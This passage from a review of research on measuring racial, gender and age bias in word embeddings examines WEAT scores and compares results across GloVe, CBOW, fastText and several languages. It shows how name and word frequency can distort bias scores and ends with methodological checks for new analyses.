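### Four averages behind each score

Each WEAT score combines four averages, one for each pairing of a name group with a set of attribute words. Because the formula subtracts twice, very different averages can give the same score. In the invented figures below, A and B are the two sets of attribute words.

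| Pattern | Group 1 with A | Group 1 with B | Group 2 with A | Group 2 with B | Final difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The groups lean in opposite directions | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Only group 2 leans | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Both lean towards A, group 1 more | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The racial associations in first-order counts resemble the pattern in the last row. Black names from the IAT appeared more often with pleasant words than with unpleasant ones (p = 0.018), and White names did so by a wider margin (p < 0.001). With the résumé names and the longer word list, Black names again appeared more often with pleasant words, but the difference was not significant.

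White names also had higher scores than Black names with *unpleasant* words, which is odd if the counts measure how favourably people write about each group. The rarity of some names may explain this. In a small corpus, an uncommon name never appears near most of the attribute words, and each missing pair scores 0. PPMI adjusts for a word's frequency when a pair occurs, but not when the count is zero. If missing pairs cut a group's average scores from 3 to 1.5 for pleasant words and from 2 to 1 for unpleasant words, the gap between them also halves, from 1 to 0.5. This alone could make White names look more strongly tied to pleasant words. Apsel and Jones didn't test this explanation, so the first-order race results are less secure than their p-values suggest.

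One remedy for zero counts is to count whole lists together. *On the Interpretability and Significance of Bias Metrics in Texts* (2021) defines PMI between two lists using how often any word from one appears near any word from the other. A single count then covers all the Black names and all the pleasant words, which should leave far fewer zeros.

Associations were more negative in second-order counts. Among the IAT names, White names were equally close to pleasant and unpleasant words, while Black names were closer to unpleasant ones. Apsel and Jones suggest that people may praise openly but express negative views indirectly, especially about marginalised groups. This explanation is speculative, because the counts don't capture the meaning of any sentence, and the second-order effect disappeared with the shorter word list.

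The career and family association resembles the middle row of the invented table. In first-order counts, men's names were equally close to career and family words (p = 0.91), while women's names were much closer to family words (p < 0.001). Women's names appeared less often than men's with career words and more often with family words. In second-order counts, only the difference in family words remained.

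Apsel and Jones conclude that women's names alone produce the effect. This describes the four averages correctly, but it assumes that equal closeness to career and family is neutral. If first names in general appear more with words like "wedding" than with words like "salary", a name equally close to both is more strongly associated with career than the average name is. A control group of names used by both men and women could settle the question.

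Arts words were closer than mathematics words to both male and female terms, but the gap was wider for female terms. Words for mental and physical disease both appeared more with words for permanence than with words for impermanence. Mental illness words moved closer to the impermanence words only in second-order counts. Young and old people's names were both associated more with pleasant words in first-order counts and more with unpleasant words in second-order counts, much as Black names from the IAT were.

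### Words for people and words for men

Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022), in *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, found a similar imbalance between men and women in a much larger body of text, using fastText vectors trained on more than 630 billion words of Common Crawl. They hypothesized that writers treat men as the default kind of person, so words for people in general should be closer to words for men than to words for women.

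Bailey and colleagues compiled 30 words for people, such as "person", "someone" and "humanity", 36 words for men and 38 for women. Six raters who didn't know the hypothesis judged how well the words fitted. The researchers then calculated each people word's average cosine similarity to the words for men and to the words for women.

The averages were 0.16 for men and 0.14 for women, with an effect size (d) of 0.47 (p < 0.001). Unlike a WEAT's d, this d involves only a single subtraction. The gap in cosines is small. In the same vectors, "scientist" has a similarity of 0.77 to "researcher" and 0.20 to "smart". But the result also held in a preregistered replication with GloVe vectors from Common Crawl. According to the supplement to *Based on billions of words on the internet, PEOPLE = MEN*, the averages there were 0.19 for men and 0.15 for women, and d was 0.67.

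The association remained when Bailey and colleagues removed "he", "man" and their female counterparts (d = 0.43 in fastText and 0.76 in GloVe). Writers' frequent use of "he" and "man" for a person of unknown sex therefore doesn't fully explain it. They left in "guys", which often refers to mixed groups, but the result didn't depend on any single word. The male words were also not significantly more common than the female words.

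The team then examined stereotypes with two lists of personality traits and a list of verbs that describe what people do. All three lists were closer overall to words for men. In the last two columns below, a positive d means the male or female words are closer to items stereotypical of women than to items stereotypical of men.

| List | Closer to male than female words, d | Lean of male words, d | Lean of female words, d |
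|---|---|---|---|
| 538 traits (145 rated as stereotypical) | 0.29 | −0.06 | 0.34 |
| 178 traits from research on stereotypes | 0.19 | −0.04 | 0.30 |
| 252 verb entries | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.54 |

Words for women were significantly closer to traits that people consider feminine, such as "compassionate", than to traits such as "brave" in every comparison. Words for men were about equally close to both kinds of trait, and none of the differences was significant. A Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) on the same lists gives effect sizes between 0.57 and 0.67, which could easily be mistaken for evidence of matching stereotypes of men and women.

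The GloVe replication had one exception, in which male words were significantly closer to the verbs associated with women (d = 0.35), though female words leaned further that way (0.66). Words for men did not lean significantly towards male stereotypes in any of the six comparisons. These results support the breakdown of the career and family test because they come from different words and far more text, although they also rely on treating equal closeness as neutral.

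### Whether people could learn the associations this way

Apsel and Jones infer that any learner sensitive to these patterns, whether a program or a person, could acquire biased associations without holding biased attitudes. The counts are enough to prove this for programs. The writers of the text may still have been hostile, but the counts can't show this, because an insult and a report about a crime victim add the same counts if they contain the same words.

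People may plausibly learn associations from text too. Apsel and Jones cite evidence that first-order counts predict the first word that people say comes to mind, and second-order counts predict which synonyms they produce. There is also some evidence that neutral words acquire a tone from their neighbours. People rate the verb "cause" as neutral, although it usually precedes words like "death" and "problems". In two experiments, students classified something unpleasant faster after briefly seeing such verbs than after seeing verbs like "restore", which tend to precede pleasant words. The experimenters didn't control what the students had read before, so this doesn't prove that text created the associations.

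Müller, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Associations Measured = Stereotypes Conveyed?*, controlled what people read. They sorted sentences about Italians from German news into sets that linked the group with fear, with admiration or with neither. To check the sets, they removed all other mentions of Italians from the news archive, inserted one set at a time and used word vectors to measure the association. People who read shortened versions of the sets formed impressions of how the text portrayed Italians that matched the measurements. This shows that readers notice such associations, but not that they come to believe them. Bailey and colleagues measured only text, so their claim that children probably absorb the link between people and men from language goes beyond their evidence.

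A more direct comparison with human reaction times gives weaker support for simple counts. In *Modelling Implicit Bias in Gender–Career Associations*, Porshnev, Kiy and colleagues tested whether 675 variants of language models could predict the average response time for each pairing of a word and a category, using career and family IAT data from 802,070 people in the United States and Britain. Variants based on direct co-occurrence had an average correlation of 0.18 with response times, compared with 0.21 for word2vec, and the best of each reached 0.49 and 0.60. The averages overstate the match because they ignore the sign of the correlation. With GloVe, for example, people responded more slowly to words that were closer together, the opposite of what was expected.

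The race results raise a different problem for the inference. A person who learned only from first-order counts would associate Black names with pleasant words, but less strongly than White names. That difference could produce a biased IAT score, because the IAT is also a relative measure, but it would not amount to dislike. A person who learned from shared neighbours might acquire a more negative association, depending on the unpleasant words.

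Apsel and Jones acknowledge that first-order bias may be less common outside web text. The small size of their corpus may not be a weakness for common words, since Porshnev and colleagues got better predictions from 200 million words of British television subtitles than from 2 billion words of British web pages. Corpus size matters more for rare names. A recount on the full C4, which is far larger than its validation portion, could show whether the first-order racial gap remains once the rarer names have appeared often enough to co-occur with most of the words on the lists.

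## The same tests with other training text, algorithms and languages

Caliskan and colleagues drew their main results from one set of vectors, which GloVe had learned from one English web crawl, so the results could depend on the crawl, the algorithm or the language. *Are We Consistently Biased?* (Lauscher and Glavaš, 2019) repeated the tests, changing one of these at a time. The link between women's names and family held through every change. The racial association held when the text changed, but disappeared with two of the three main algorithms.

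### GloVe on web pages, Wikipedia and tweets

Lauscher and Glavaš first kept GloVe and varied the training text. In the table, "n.s." marks effects that are not significant.

| Association tested | Common Crawl | Wikipedia | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects: pleasantness | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Instruments, weapons: pleasantness | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| White, Black names from the IAT: pleasantness | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
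| White, Black names from résumés: pleasantness, 25 words each | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| White, Black names from résumés: pleasantness, 8 words each | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Men's, women's names: career and family | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Mathematics, arts: male and female terms | 1.1 | 1.2 | −0.2 (n.s.) |
| Science, arts: male and female terms | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.6 (n.s.) |
| Mental, physical disease: temporary and permanent | 1.4 | 1.3 | 0.7 (n.s.) |
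| Young, old people's names: pleasantness | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.8 (n.s.) |

All three racial tests are significant on all three kinds of text, so the association is not limited to web crawls. The differences between Common Crawl and Wikipedia are mostly too small to interpret. On Common Crawl, the effects for race and for career and family are each about 0.1 higher than Caliskan and colleagues reported, so details of the vectors or the calculation can evidently change d by that much.

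Vectors trained on tweets appeared less biased than vectors trained on an encyclopedia, which surprised Lauscher and Glavaš. The tests on flowers and weapons, which don't measure social bias, also gave lower scores on tweets. Associations of every kind seem to be weaker in these vectors, so the lower racial scores are poor evidence that people on Twitter write more fairly about race. Scores fell more on the gender tests than on the racial ones. The mathematics test may have failed because few people tweet about algebra or geometry.

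### Three programs on the same text

The more important comparison used different programs on the same text, English Wikipedia. CBOW is the continuous bag-of-words version of word2vec.

| Association tested | GloVe | CBOW | fastText |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects: pleasantness | 1.41 | 1.20 | 1.67 |
| Instruments, weapons: pleasantness | 1.45 | 1.38 | 1.55 |
| White, Black names from the IAT: pleasantness | 1.16 | −0.28 (n.s.) | −0.09 (n.s.) |
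| White, Black names from résumés: pleasantness, 25 words each | 1.36 | −0.35 (n.s.) | −0.17 (n.s.) |
| White, Black names from résumés: pleasantness, 8 words each | 1.40 | −0.36 (n.s.) | −0.18 (n.s.) |
| Men's, women's names: career and family | 1.75 | 1.78 | 1.83 |
| Mathematics, arts: male and female terms | 1.16 | 1.28 | 1.30 |
| Science, arts: male and female terms | 1.28 | 0.39 (n.s.) | 1.30 |
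| Mental, physical disease: temporary and permanent | 1.35 | 1.55 | 1.72 |
| Young, old people's names: pleasantness | 1.17 | 0.09 (n.s.) | −0.61 (n.s.) |

With GloVe, White names are much closer to pleasant words than Black names are. With CBOW and fastText, this gap disappears, and Black names are slightly closer. With 32 names per group, chance could hide a small racial effect in the first of these tests, but is very unlikely to hide one as large as GloVe's. The effect for career and family stays between 1.75 and 1.83. All three programs used Wikipedia, so differences in what people wrote cannot explain the contrast.

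CBOW and fastText fail the tests that combine first names with pleasantness, which are the three racial tests and the age test. (CBOW also fails the test on science and arts.) Both models place flowers near pleasant words, so their vectors for pleasant and unpleasant words must be usable. They also separate men's names from women's on career and family, so their vectors for common first names must be usable too. The choice of cosine similarity does not explain the failures. Lauscher and Glavaš repeated the fastText tests with the straight-line distance between vectors, and the racial effects stayed between −0.2 and −0.1.

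### Word pieces or rare names

Lauscher and Glavaš suggest that fastText may be less prone to bias because it uses pieces of words, which makes a name's vector depend less on the words that appear near it.

Their own results count against this. CBOW uses no word pieces, yet its racial scores are even lower than fastText's. FastText's associations aren't weaker in general either, since it has the highest score of the three programs in all six tests that don't combine first names with pleasantness. Word pieces could still affect unusual names in particular, but they can't be the whole explanation.

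The results might instead reflect how rare some of the names are. Many of the Black names on the lists are uncommon, whereas the career and family test uses common names like John and Amy. Rare names appear in few contexts, and the programs handle scarce data differently. *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (Valentini, Sosa and colleagues, 2022) found, using vectors trained on Wikipedia, that GloVe in particular tends to place words of similar frequency near each other. If the pleasant words on the lists are more common than the unpleasant ones, this tendency would draw the more common White names towards the pleasant words, regardless of what people had written about either group.

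This explanation implies that GloVe exaggerates the racial association. But the association may be real, and CBOW and fastText may miss it because they learn too little about rare names. The Wikipedia comparison doesn't show which explanation is right, because Lauscher and Glavaš didn't match the names by frequency. They also didn't run CBOW or fastText on Common Crawl, where rare names appear far more often.

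### Later comparisons of programs

A second experiment with fixed text gave a different result for CBOW. Borah, Barman and Awekar (2021), in *Are Word Embedding Methods Stable and Should We Care About It?*, trained the same three programs on a Wikipedia sample of only 46 million tokens. They trained each one three times with different random starting numbers and reported the highest and lowest effect.

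| Association tested | GloVe | CBOW | fastText |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, Black names from the IAT: pleasantness | 0.39 to 0.40 | 0.59 to 0.64 | 0.35 to 0.36 |
| Men's, women's names: career and family | 1.74 to 1.80 | 1.75 to 1.77 | 1.89 to 1.90 |
| Science, arts: male and female terms | 1.22 to 1.28 | 0.29 to 0.42 | 1.08 to 1.09 |
| Young, old people's names: pleasantness | 0.87 to 1.16 | −0.04 to 0.06 | 0.80 to 0.83 |

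(Borah and colleagues label the second test as one of pleasantness, but the published figures they list beside it belong to the career and family test.)

The gender effect again barely depends on the program, and CBOW again does poorly on age and on science and arts. But the racial effect is positive in all three programs and largest in CBOW. Word pieces and rare names would not lead us to expect this pattern, and random starting numbers changed the racial scores by at most 0.05, which is too little to explain it.

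These racial results are weak evidence. Borah and colleagues give no p-values. With all 64 names, an effect of 0.6 would be significant, but one of 0.4 would fall just short of significance. Some names were probably missing, since the team dropped every word that occurred fewer than five times in a small sample. The two experiments may therefore have compared different names.

Word2vec vectors from Google News do contain the racial association. Caliskan and colleagues found it, and Ono and colleagues found it again in 2026, with effects of 0.67 for the IAT's names and 1.31 for the résumé names. Google News supplied far more text than Wikipedia has, which fits the idea that CBOW needs more text to learn about rare names. But the vectors may not come from CBOW. *Wide range screening of algorithmic bias in word embedding models* (2019), a comparison of seven ready-made embeddings, lists them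 as skip-gram.

Ono and colleagues used whitening to correct for vectors that bunch together. After whitening, the two effects fell to 0.22 (not significant) and 0.78 (significant). The effect for career and family fell only slightly, from 1.89 to 1.81.

The same team tested five models that give a word a different vector in each sentence: GPT-2, Google's BERT, Facebook's RoBERTa, and retrained versions of BERT and RoBERTa. To get one vector per word, they averaged its vectors from up to 20 sentences. The table includes seven models, these five plus GloVe and word2vec.

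| Association tested | Significant before whitening | Significant after whitening |
|---|---|---|
| White, Black names from the IAT: pleasantness | 7 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
| White, Black names from résumés: pleasantness, 25 words each | 5 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
| Men's, women's names: career and family | 6 of 7 | 6 of 7 |

After whitening, only the retrained RoBERTa has a significant racial effect with both sets of names. The whitened results deserve some weight because whitening also brought the cosines of GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa closer to people's ratings of how related two words are. For GPT-2, the correlation with one set of ratings rose from 0.26 to 0.62. A racial result from one model and one list of names is therefore fragile, even in models newer than GloVe.

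Comparisons limited to gender also find that bias depends little on the algorithm. *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps* (2026) compares embeddings from GloVe, fastText and both versions of word2vec with statistics on gender gaps in the United States, and reports gender bias in all four.

Results for gender may be more consistent than those for race because English text often marks gender, with pronouns and titles as well as names. English has no pronouns for race, so a program must learn racial associations from scarcer clues. In *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors*, Dev and Phillips (2019) calculated the direction from ten common men's names to ten common women's names in GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia. This direction had a cosine similarity of 0.81 with a gender axis built from pairs like "he" and "she", and they found similarly high values with other training text.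 Unrelated directions in 300 dimensions would have a cosine similarity near 0.

*An Empirical Study on the Fairness of Pre-trained Word Embeddings* (Sesari, Hort and Sarro, 2022) compared 15 ready-made embeddings on four measures and found fastText the least biased in 8 of 12 cases. This doesn't establish fastText as the safest choice, because ready-made embeddings differ in their training text as well as their program, and in the Wikipedia experiment fastText had the strongest gender associations of the three.

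### Seven languages

For the language comparison, Lauscher and Glavaš used fastText vectors trained on Wikipedia in seven languages. They machine-translated the word lists and had native speakers correct the translations. Where a translation had male and female forms, such as the German "Freund" and "Freundin" for "friend", they included both so that grammatical gender would not inflate the gender scores.

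| Language | Career and family | Mathematics and arts | Science and arts |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.83 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| German | 1.59 | 0.46 (n.s.) | 0.05 (n.s.) |
| Spanish | 1.67 | 1.47 | 1.16 |
| Italian | 1.72 | 1.00 | 0.10 (n.s.) |
| Croatian | 1.83 | 0.72 (n.s.) | 0.13 (n.s.) |
| Russian | 1.87 | 0.59 (n.s.) | 0.37 (n.s.) |
| Turkish | 1.85 | −0.88 | 1.72 |

The career and family effect is large in every language tested, but the tests all use the original English names. The Turkish test, for example, measures how strongly names like Paul and Lisa are associated with Turkish words for career and family. Turkish articles that mention a Paul or a Lisa are probably mostly about foreigners, so the result may be weak evidence of how Turkish writers describe Turkish men and women.

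The other two gender tests use translated words throughout, and only English and Spanish show the expected association in both. In Turkish, mathematics is closer to female terms than the arts are, while science is strongly associated with male terms. Lauscher and Glavaš take the low German scores as a sign that German text is less biased, since the German Wikipedia is too large for a lack of text to explain them. That is possible, but with lists of about eight words, individual translations can change the score a lot.

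They also combined the vectors of two languages in one space, as developers do to make a program trained in one language work in another. They aligned the languages with a dictionary of 5,000 common words, then compared names in one language with career and family words in the other. All 42 combinations gave a significant effect, with sizes between 0.95 and 1.90, so the association can carry over when developers reuse a program across languages.

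Lauscher and Glavaš could not run the racial tests outside English because most of the names were missing from the other languages' vectors. A null result would have been hard to interpret anyway, since fastText vectors trained on the English Wikipedia show no racial association.

This leaves little support for the claim that racial bias in word vectors is universal. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues claimed in the title of their preprint that meanings learned from text "necessarily" contain human biases. For race, CBOW and fastText are counterexamples to the strong version of that claim, at least as the WEAT measures bias, because training on Wikipedia did not give them the association it gave GloVe. Whether vectors in other languages contain racial bias is a separate question, and American first names are a poor way to answer it. A Croatian or Hindi test needs groups and names that matter to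 people who write in that language. *BhashaKritika* (2025), a project that generates training text for Indian languages, uses Hindi word lists for caste, region and religion as well as for race and gender.

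## How name and word frequency distort the scores

A word's vector also depends on how common the word is. In most English text, Black American first names are rarer than White ones, and "she" is rarer than "he". A bias score that seems to show how people write about a group may therefore partly show how often they mention it. The clearest warning about race comes from a study of American tweets, and the clearest evidence on gender comes from experiments that scrambled the text of Wikipedia.

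### Racial scores in 214 metropolitan areas

Austin van Loon, Salvatore Giorgi, Robb Willer and Johannes Eichstaedt asked whether the racial names test can detect which parts of the United States are more prejudiced. For *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions* (2022), they collected tweets from 2010 to 2014, located them by coordinates or user profile, and removed retweets. This left 1.12 billion tweets from 214 of the country's 384 metropolitan areas.

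Many areas had too few tweets to train good vectors from scratch, so the team first trained one continuous bag-of-words word2vec model on about a million tweets drawn equally from every area. For each area, they then continued the training on 500,000 local tweets and ran the test on the result, using the names and the pleasant and unpleasant words from the 2017 *Science* article. They repeated this five times and averaged the scores. A higher score means White names are closer to pleasant words, relative to Black names.

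They compared the scores with five measures of racial animus:

- **Implicit bias:** the average race IAT score of people who took the test online.
- **Explicit bias:** how much more warmly the same people said they felt towards White than Black Americans.
- **Racial resentment:** White respondents' answers to a standard set of survey questions.
- **Opposition to affirmative action:** White respondents' answers in the same survey.
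- **Residential segregation:** how unevenly Black and White residents are spread across the area.

The first column of results below gives plain correlations. The other columns come from regressions that control for other features of the areas. The standard controls are poverty, population, density, education, rural share and region. "n.s." marks results that are not significant.

| Measure | No controls | Standard controls | Black share of population | Relative frequency of Black names |
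|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit bias | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.06 (n.s.) |
| Explicit bias | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.10 (n.s.) |
| Racial resentment | −0.19 | −0.10 | −0.09 (n.s.) | −0.05 (n.s.) |
| Opposition to affirmative action | −0.23 | −0.18 | −0.12 (n.s.) | −0.08 (n.s.) |
| Residential segregation | −0.19 | −0.12 | −0.12 (n.s.) | −0.12 (n.s.) |

All five correlations are significant, both without controls and with the standard controls, but three have the wrong sign. Areas with more racial resentment, more opposition to affirmative action and more segregation had *lower* anti-Black scores. Only the two IAT-site measures have the expected sign, and a researcher who had looked only at those could have reported that tweets reveal regional prejudice.

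The last column controls only for Black names' share of all occurrences of the listed names, and no correlation remains significant. Van Loon and colleagues conclude that the scores are only a noisy proxy for how rare Black names are in each area's tweets.

The table supports this more strongly for implicit bias and racial resentment, whose coefficients fall by about three quarters, than for segregation. The segregation coefficient falls only from −0.19 to −0.12, which is also its value with the standard controls, so name frequency explains at most part of the segregation result.

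### How a rare name moves towards unpleasant words

The proposed mechanism has four steps:

1. Training tends to separate common words from rare ones, whatever the words mean.
2. Pleasant words tend to be more common than unpleasant words. Caliskan, Ajay and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Bias in Word Embeddings*, found a correlation of 0.23 between frequency and pleasantness across nearly 20,000 words that people had rated.
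3. A common name therefore ends up a little closer to pleasant words, and a rare name a little closer to unpleasant ones.
4. Twitter users mention Black names less often where fewer Black Americans live, so the test gives those areas a higher anti-Black score.

Suppose people in two cities write about Black and White residents in the same tone. White names are common in both cities and have an association score of 0.06. Black names are fairly common in the first city and score 0.05, but they are rare in the second and score 0.01. The gap is 0.01 in the first city and 0.05 in the second, so the second looks five times as biased.

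This mechanism also explains the wrong signs. If a high score mainly indicates that an area has few Black residents, it will correlate positively with any measure that is higher in such areas and negatively with any that is lower. The IAT averages may be higher there partly because they include respondents of every race, while the two survey measures cover only White respondents.

Van Loon and colleagues took the first two steps from earlier research and did not test them in their own vectors. Their regression also leaves another explanation open. Where few Black people live, residents may mention Black names mainly when they discuss celebrities or crime reports, while people elsewhere also mention friends and colleagues. The names would then appear near different words in the two places, and the score would reflect a real difference in the text that correlates with name frequency. The claim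 that the measured bias is a "complete methodological artifact" therefore goes further than the evidence supports. Scrambling each area's tweets and retraining the vectors would show how much of the pattern comes from frequency alone.

### What this implies for a single web crawl

The fourth step concerns differences between places, so it doesn't apply to one set of vectors trained on one crawl. The Twitter study therefore doesn't refute the result that White names are closer to pleasant words in the Common Crawl vectors.

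Black names are also rarer than White names in large collections of text. Wolfe and Caliskan (2021), in *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, found that mostly female and mostly non-White names were less common in the training text of four language models. According to van Loon and colleagues, Wolfe and Caliskan also found that the rarer a minority name was, the more negative its associations were. Part of the racial gap in web vectors could therefore come from frequency, although the Twitter study can't show how much.

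A bigger crawl gives the program more examples of each rare name, but it may not fix the problem because Black names would still be just as rare relative to White ones. In 2017, the researchers deleted the rarest names, which reduced the problem but didn't remove it because they did not match the remaining names on frequency.

Frequency might also explain why whitening shrinks racial scores more than others, a question Ono and colleagues left open. In *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, Valentini and colleagues found that the two directions of greatest variation closely follow word frequency. Whitening weakens those directions, which should most affect lists that contain rare words, such as the IAT's Black names. In the GloVe model where those names lost most of their effect, the effect for flowers and insects barely changed, from 1.17 to 1.18. Nobody has tested this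 explanation directly. The résumé names kept a significant effect, so frequency is unlikely to account for the whole racial gap.

### Common words and the masculine default

The debate about gender began with a 2022 study in which Caliskan and colleagues calculated a gender score for each of the 100,000 most common words in the two best-known sets of Common Crawl vectors, GloVe from 2014 and fastText from 2017. They used the same single-word test and the same eight female and eight male terms as the 2017 comparison with occupations. The table gives the percentage of words that were closer to the male terms.

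| Most common words | GloVe | fastText |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93% | 83% |
| 1,000 | 77% | 65% |
| 10,000 | 65% | 58% |
| 100,000 | 55% | 57% |

Many of these associations are weak. Among the 1,000 most common words in GloVe, only 49 were strongly associated with men (effect size above 0.8) and 17 with women. But the direction is consistent, and the share of words associated with men rises with word frequency in both sets of vectors.

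Caliskan and colleagues interpreted this as direct evidence of a "masculine default", meaning that online English consists mainly of content about men. They also suggested that fastText's lower figures reflect better representation of women in the later crawl. The second claim is weak, because the program changed along with the text, and at 100,000 words fastText has the slightly higher male share.

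The first claim depends on whether a word's score reflects its neighbours. If common words score as male simply because they are common, the table would look the same even if the words had no masculine content.

### Gender scores from scrambled text

Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2022), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, tested whether word frequency affects gender bias scores. Their score was a word's average cosine similarity to eight female terms minus its average similarity to eight male terms.

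In ready-made GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia and news, the score fell steadily as words became more common. Roughly the 3,200 most common words leaned strongly male, and rarer words leaned female. In word2vec vectors from Google News, rarer words leaned slightly female, and only the 100 or so most common words shifted strongly towards male. When the team trained GloVe and skip-gram, the other version of word2vec, on the 2021 English Wikipedia, common words again leaned male in both sets of vectors.

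A masculine default would also produce the results so far. To separate the two explanations, Valentini and colleagues made five copies of Wikipedia and randomly shuffled the words in each. Each word was as common as before, but its neighbours were random. An occurrence of "war" was no more likely to be near "he" than an occurrence of any other word was. A measure of how people write about men and women should find no difference between them in such text.

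GloVe and skip-gram both still gave male scores to common words. The scores became more male as word frequency rose, and were strongly male for words that occurred more than about 10,000 times. Rare words tended to score female in GloVe and slightly male in skip-gram.

The distortion probably comes from the difference in frequency between male and female words. In the Wikipedia text, "he" appears 11.8 million times and "she" 3.5 million. The eight male terms together appear 24.8 million times and the eight female terms 8.4 million. If training draws common words together, a common word will move towards "he" and "his" even if the text doesn't associate it with men.

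GloVe's vectors encode word frequency even when the training text is scrambled. This is surprising because GloVe also has a separate constant for each word. In scrambled text, the number of times two words are expected to appear together is proportional to the product of their frequencies, so its logarithm is a sum of one term for each word. The constants could in principle account for both terms and leave nothing for the vectors to encode.

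The team also tested a measure based on direct counts:

bias(x) = log [ P(x | female terms) / P(x | male terms) ]

P(x | female terms) is the chance of finding the word x near a female term. This measure leaned slightly male at all frequencies in both the real and the scrambled text, with no clear trend as frequency changed. Because the lean also appeared in the scrambled text, it is not good evidence of a masculine default.

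The evidence favours Valentini and colleagues' explanation for the rise in male scores among common words. Caliskan and colleagues reported no control on scrambled text, and the scrambled Wikipedia text reproduces the general pattern they found. The test can't show how much of the 77% in the Common Crawl vectors is spurious, because it used different text and vectors, but that percentage can no longer count as direct evidence of how people write. The claim that English text mentions men more often than women still stands, at least for Wikipedia, though a simple count of pronouns is better evidence for it than word vectors are.

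### Changing the frequency of one word

Scrambled text has no meaning, so it might exaggerate the influence of frequency in ordinary text. A second experiment, in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, kept the sentences intact. Valentini and colleagues deleted random Wikipedia sentences containing "he" until the word appeared 1 million, 100,000 or 10,000 times, while "she" still appeared more than 3 million times. They retrained the vectors on each version and scored 4,384 words by their similarity to "she" minus their similarity to "he".

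Random deletion should make little difference to a good measure. Suppose that "war" appears near 40 of every 10,000 uses of "he". If nine tenths of the sentences with "he" disappear at random, "war" will still appear near about 4 of every 1,000, so the association is the same. The scores nevertheless changed with all three programs:

- **GloVe:** Common words moved towards whichever pronoun was more common, and rare words towards the rarer one. When "he" was rare enough, "war" and "battle" scored as more female than "hostess", while "lioness" could score as more male than "wrestler".
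- **fastText:** Scores became more female for words of every frequency as "he" became rarer. In the end, all the groups of words they compared leaned female on average.
- **Skip-gram:** Only common words changed much, again becoming more female as "he" became rarer.

The experiment has a small flaw, since deleting sentences with "he" also deletes the other words in them, including many uses of "his" and "him". But similar shifts appeared when the team varied the frequency of "european" relative to "african" and of "poor" relative to "rich", so the problem isn't specific to male pronouns.

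The same paper refines the first step of the explanation for the Twitter result. Skip-gram and fastText mainly draw common words together and leave rare words more scattered, whereas GloVe groups rare words too. In scrambled text, similarity depended on frequency in all 78 combinations of program and training settings that the researchers tried. Replacing cosine similarity with a measure based on straight-line distance did not help. The researchers did not test the continuous bag-of-words version that van Loon and colleagues used, so the exact form of the distortion in the Twitter vectors is unknown.

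Word frequency can also shift a group axis. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Double-Hard Debias*, retrained GloVe after doubling the number of sentences with "boy". The difference between the vectors for "boy" and "girl" changed in length by 5.8%, compared with 1.8% for "man" and "woman", and its direction relative to other gender pairs also changed. These shifts are modest, and the paper doesn't report how much the vectors would change if GloVe were retrained on the same text. Still, they suggest that replacing a WEAT with an axis does not remove the distortion from word frequency.

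### Gender associations that frequency does not explain

Frequency explains why common words as a group lean one way, but not why words of similar frequency lean in different directions. It also doesn't explain why "teaspoon" is associated with women and "circuit" with men. In their 2022 study, Caliskan and colleagues also took the 1,000 most common words clearly associated with women and the 1,000 most common clearly associated with men, and grouped them by meaning. The female groups included cooking, fashion, beauty and sexual content, while the male groups included engineering, sports, religion and war.

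In GloVe, the more female words were slightly more pleasant, with a correlation of 0.07 across the whole list and 0.16 among the 1,000 most common words. Frequency alone would associate women with unpleasant words, because rare words tend to score as female and are on average less pleasant.

*Based on billions of words on the internet*, by Bailey and colleagues, found that words for people are closer to words for men than to words for women. This is also better evidence of a male default than the count of common words, because it did not depend on very common words like "he". A test on scrambled text would make the evidence stronger.

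*The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (Guilbeault and Desikan, 2026) shows how to build such checks into a study. It tests whether abstract words, such as "justice", are more closely associated with men than concrete words, such as "rock", are. The researchers used people's ratings of about 40,000 words, from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete), and measured each word's gender association in 12 language models, including static embeddings and recent generative models.

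For single words, the average correlation between male association and concreteness was −0.085, or −0.091 with frequency held constant. An ordinary regression assumes that the effect of frequency follows a straight line, which may not be true, but the link also remained when the words were divided into five frequency bands and each band was tested separately. For phrases, the correlation was stronger, at −0.252, but the frequency, length and part of speech of the words in each phrase accounted for about half of it. The association for single words therefore seems to be real but tiny, since a correlation of −0.085 accounts for less than 1% of the variation.

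### Checks for a new analysis

The most useful precaution is to match the names on frequency before running the test, pairing each Black name with a White name that is about equally common in the training text. The GloVe and fastText files list words from most to least common, so an analyst can get a word's frequency rank from its position without having the original text. The pleasant and unpleasant words need matching too, since the distortion depends on frequency differences in both pairs of lists.

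Matching names by frequency can introduce other differences, because White names as rare as Lakisha may be old-fashioned, foreign or unusually spelled, with associations of their own. When close matches are impossible, the analyst can plot each name's score against its frequency and see whether Black and White names still differ at the same frequency. For people who train their own vectors, Valentini and colleagues suggest duplicating documents at random until the two groups' words are equally common. They concede that this is difficult with long lists, because a document that contains one name often contains others.

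Studies should use several name lists that come from different sources and differ in how common their names are. If the racial gap is large with rare names and disappears with common ones, frequency is a likely cause. If the gap stays about the same size, frequency is a less convincing explanation. Studies that compare regions, periods or websites should also report how often each group's names appear in each body of text and include that figure as a control, as van Loon and colleagues recommend. Their results show that the usual controls for poverty, education and population don't account for name frequency.

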